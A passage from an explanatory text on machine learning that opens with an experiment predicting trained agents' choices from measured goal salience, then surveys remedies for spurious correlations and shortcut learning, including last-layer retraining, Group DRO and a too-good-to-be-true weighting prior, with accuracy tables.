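A harder test was to fit the method only to agents with one stage of training, then predict the choices of agents with two. The divergence was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. On the left-out cases, a version that considered only the last stage did much worse than the full method (0.207), so earlier goals matter. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method (0.155), which suggests that the method captures little of the effect of order.

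The experiment covers one kind of network, one training algorithm and one simple world, with a single agent for each type of training. The researchers also knew in advance that colour and shape were the features to measure. Nobody has a complete list of the features that could define a language model's goals, and the value of a goal may not be the sum of separate parts. The results show that salience measured in some agents can be used to forecast the behaviour of others, but they do not yet show that this would work for a large model.

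### Retraining with balanced groups

Once a test has revealed a spurious feature, a developer can try to make the network rely on it less. Last-layer retraining trains only the network's final layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. The method depends on information about the core feature that is present just before the final layer but goes unused, as the experiments with hybrid networks showed.

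Le and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18 with the skin photographs:

| Group | Before | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 81% |
| Benign, with patch | 99% | 99% |
| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 75% |
| Malignant, with patch | 37% | 51% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

The network detected many more malignant lesions, but it also raised more false alarms on benign ones without a patch. It still missed about half the malignant lesions with a patch. Disconnecting the units most focused on the patch before retraining raised accuracy on these lesions a little further, to 56%. The gain was probably limited partly because many units respond to both the patch and the lesion, so a new final layer can't use one without the other.

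Group weighting instead changes how much each example counts while the whole network trains. If 95% of waterbirds are on water and 5% on land, giving each waterbird on land 19 times the weight makes the two groups count equally. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training so that the groups with the highest loss count most.

Both remedies require the developer to know the spurious feature and label it in at least some examples. They also need enough exceptions, because giving a picture more weight adds no new information, and a network can memorise a few heavily weighted pictures. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, two examples per group were often too few for either last-layer retraining or Group DRO. Group DRO also made the models less accurate or less confident on the larger groups.

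### Treating easy solutions as suspect

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023), in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, propose a remedy for shortcuts that nobody has identified. They argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have a very simple solution, so a feature that even a tiny network can use is probably a shortcut.

This idea is useful first as a warning. The researchers trained a very simple model and a much larger network, ResNet-56, on handwritten digits. In one version, each digit's colour helped to identify it.

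| Digits used for training and testing | Simple model | ResNet-56 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 99.6% | 8.8 points |
| Coloured | 97.0% | 99.9% | 2.9 points |

The simple model almost matched the large network on the coloured digits, which suggested that both were using an easy feature. After training on coloured digits, the large network was only 38.4% accurate on ordinary ones.

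The warning is hard to interpret without a comparison. The simple model also reached 90.8% on ordinary digits, which had no planted shortcut, because telling digits apart is fairly easy. A developer who had only the coloured digits would have to decide whether a difference of 2.9 points was suspiciously small.

The second use is to change the training of the large network. Each example receives the weight

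$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the small network gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.98 for one picture and 0.30 for another, their weights are 0.02 and 0.70, so the second picture counts 35 times as much.

Dagaev and colleagues tested this on every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, after adding a shortcut to 30% of the training pictures. The shortcut was either a short coloured line in the corner or faint noise over the whole picture. The weighting made the large network rely less on the shortcut. Its accuracy rose when the shortcut was misleading and fell slightly when the shortcut was helpful. Weights from another large network were worse at separating pictures with the shortcut from those without it, which supports the idea that the network that produces the weights needs to be small.

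The developer can use the method without identifying the shortcut, but must assume that easy features are probably spurious. If the core feature is easy to learn, the method will reduce the weight of good examples. If the shortcut is hard to extract, as a person's gender in a photograph may be, a very small network could miss it.

Of the 12 remedies the paper compares, including its own, six require the developer to know the shortcut in advance. Another approach is to train a model on many known shortcuts in the hope that it also learns to resist unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested this with two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, keeping some types of spurious correlation out of the training set. As the training set included more types, accuracy on the unseen types rose, but accuracy on pictures without a misleading feature fell. The models may have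 learned to avoid the obvious answer even when it was right.
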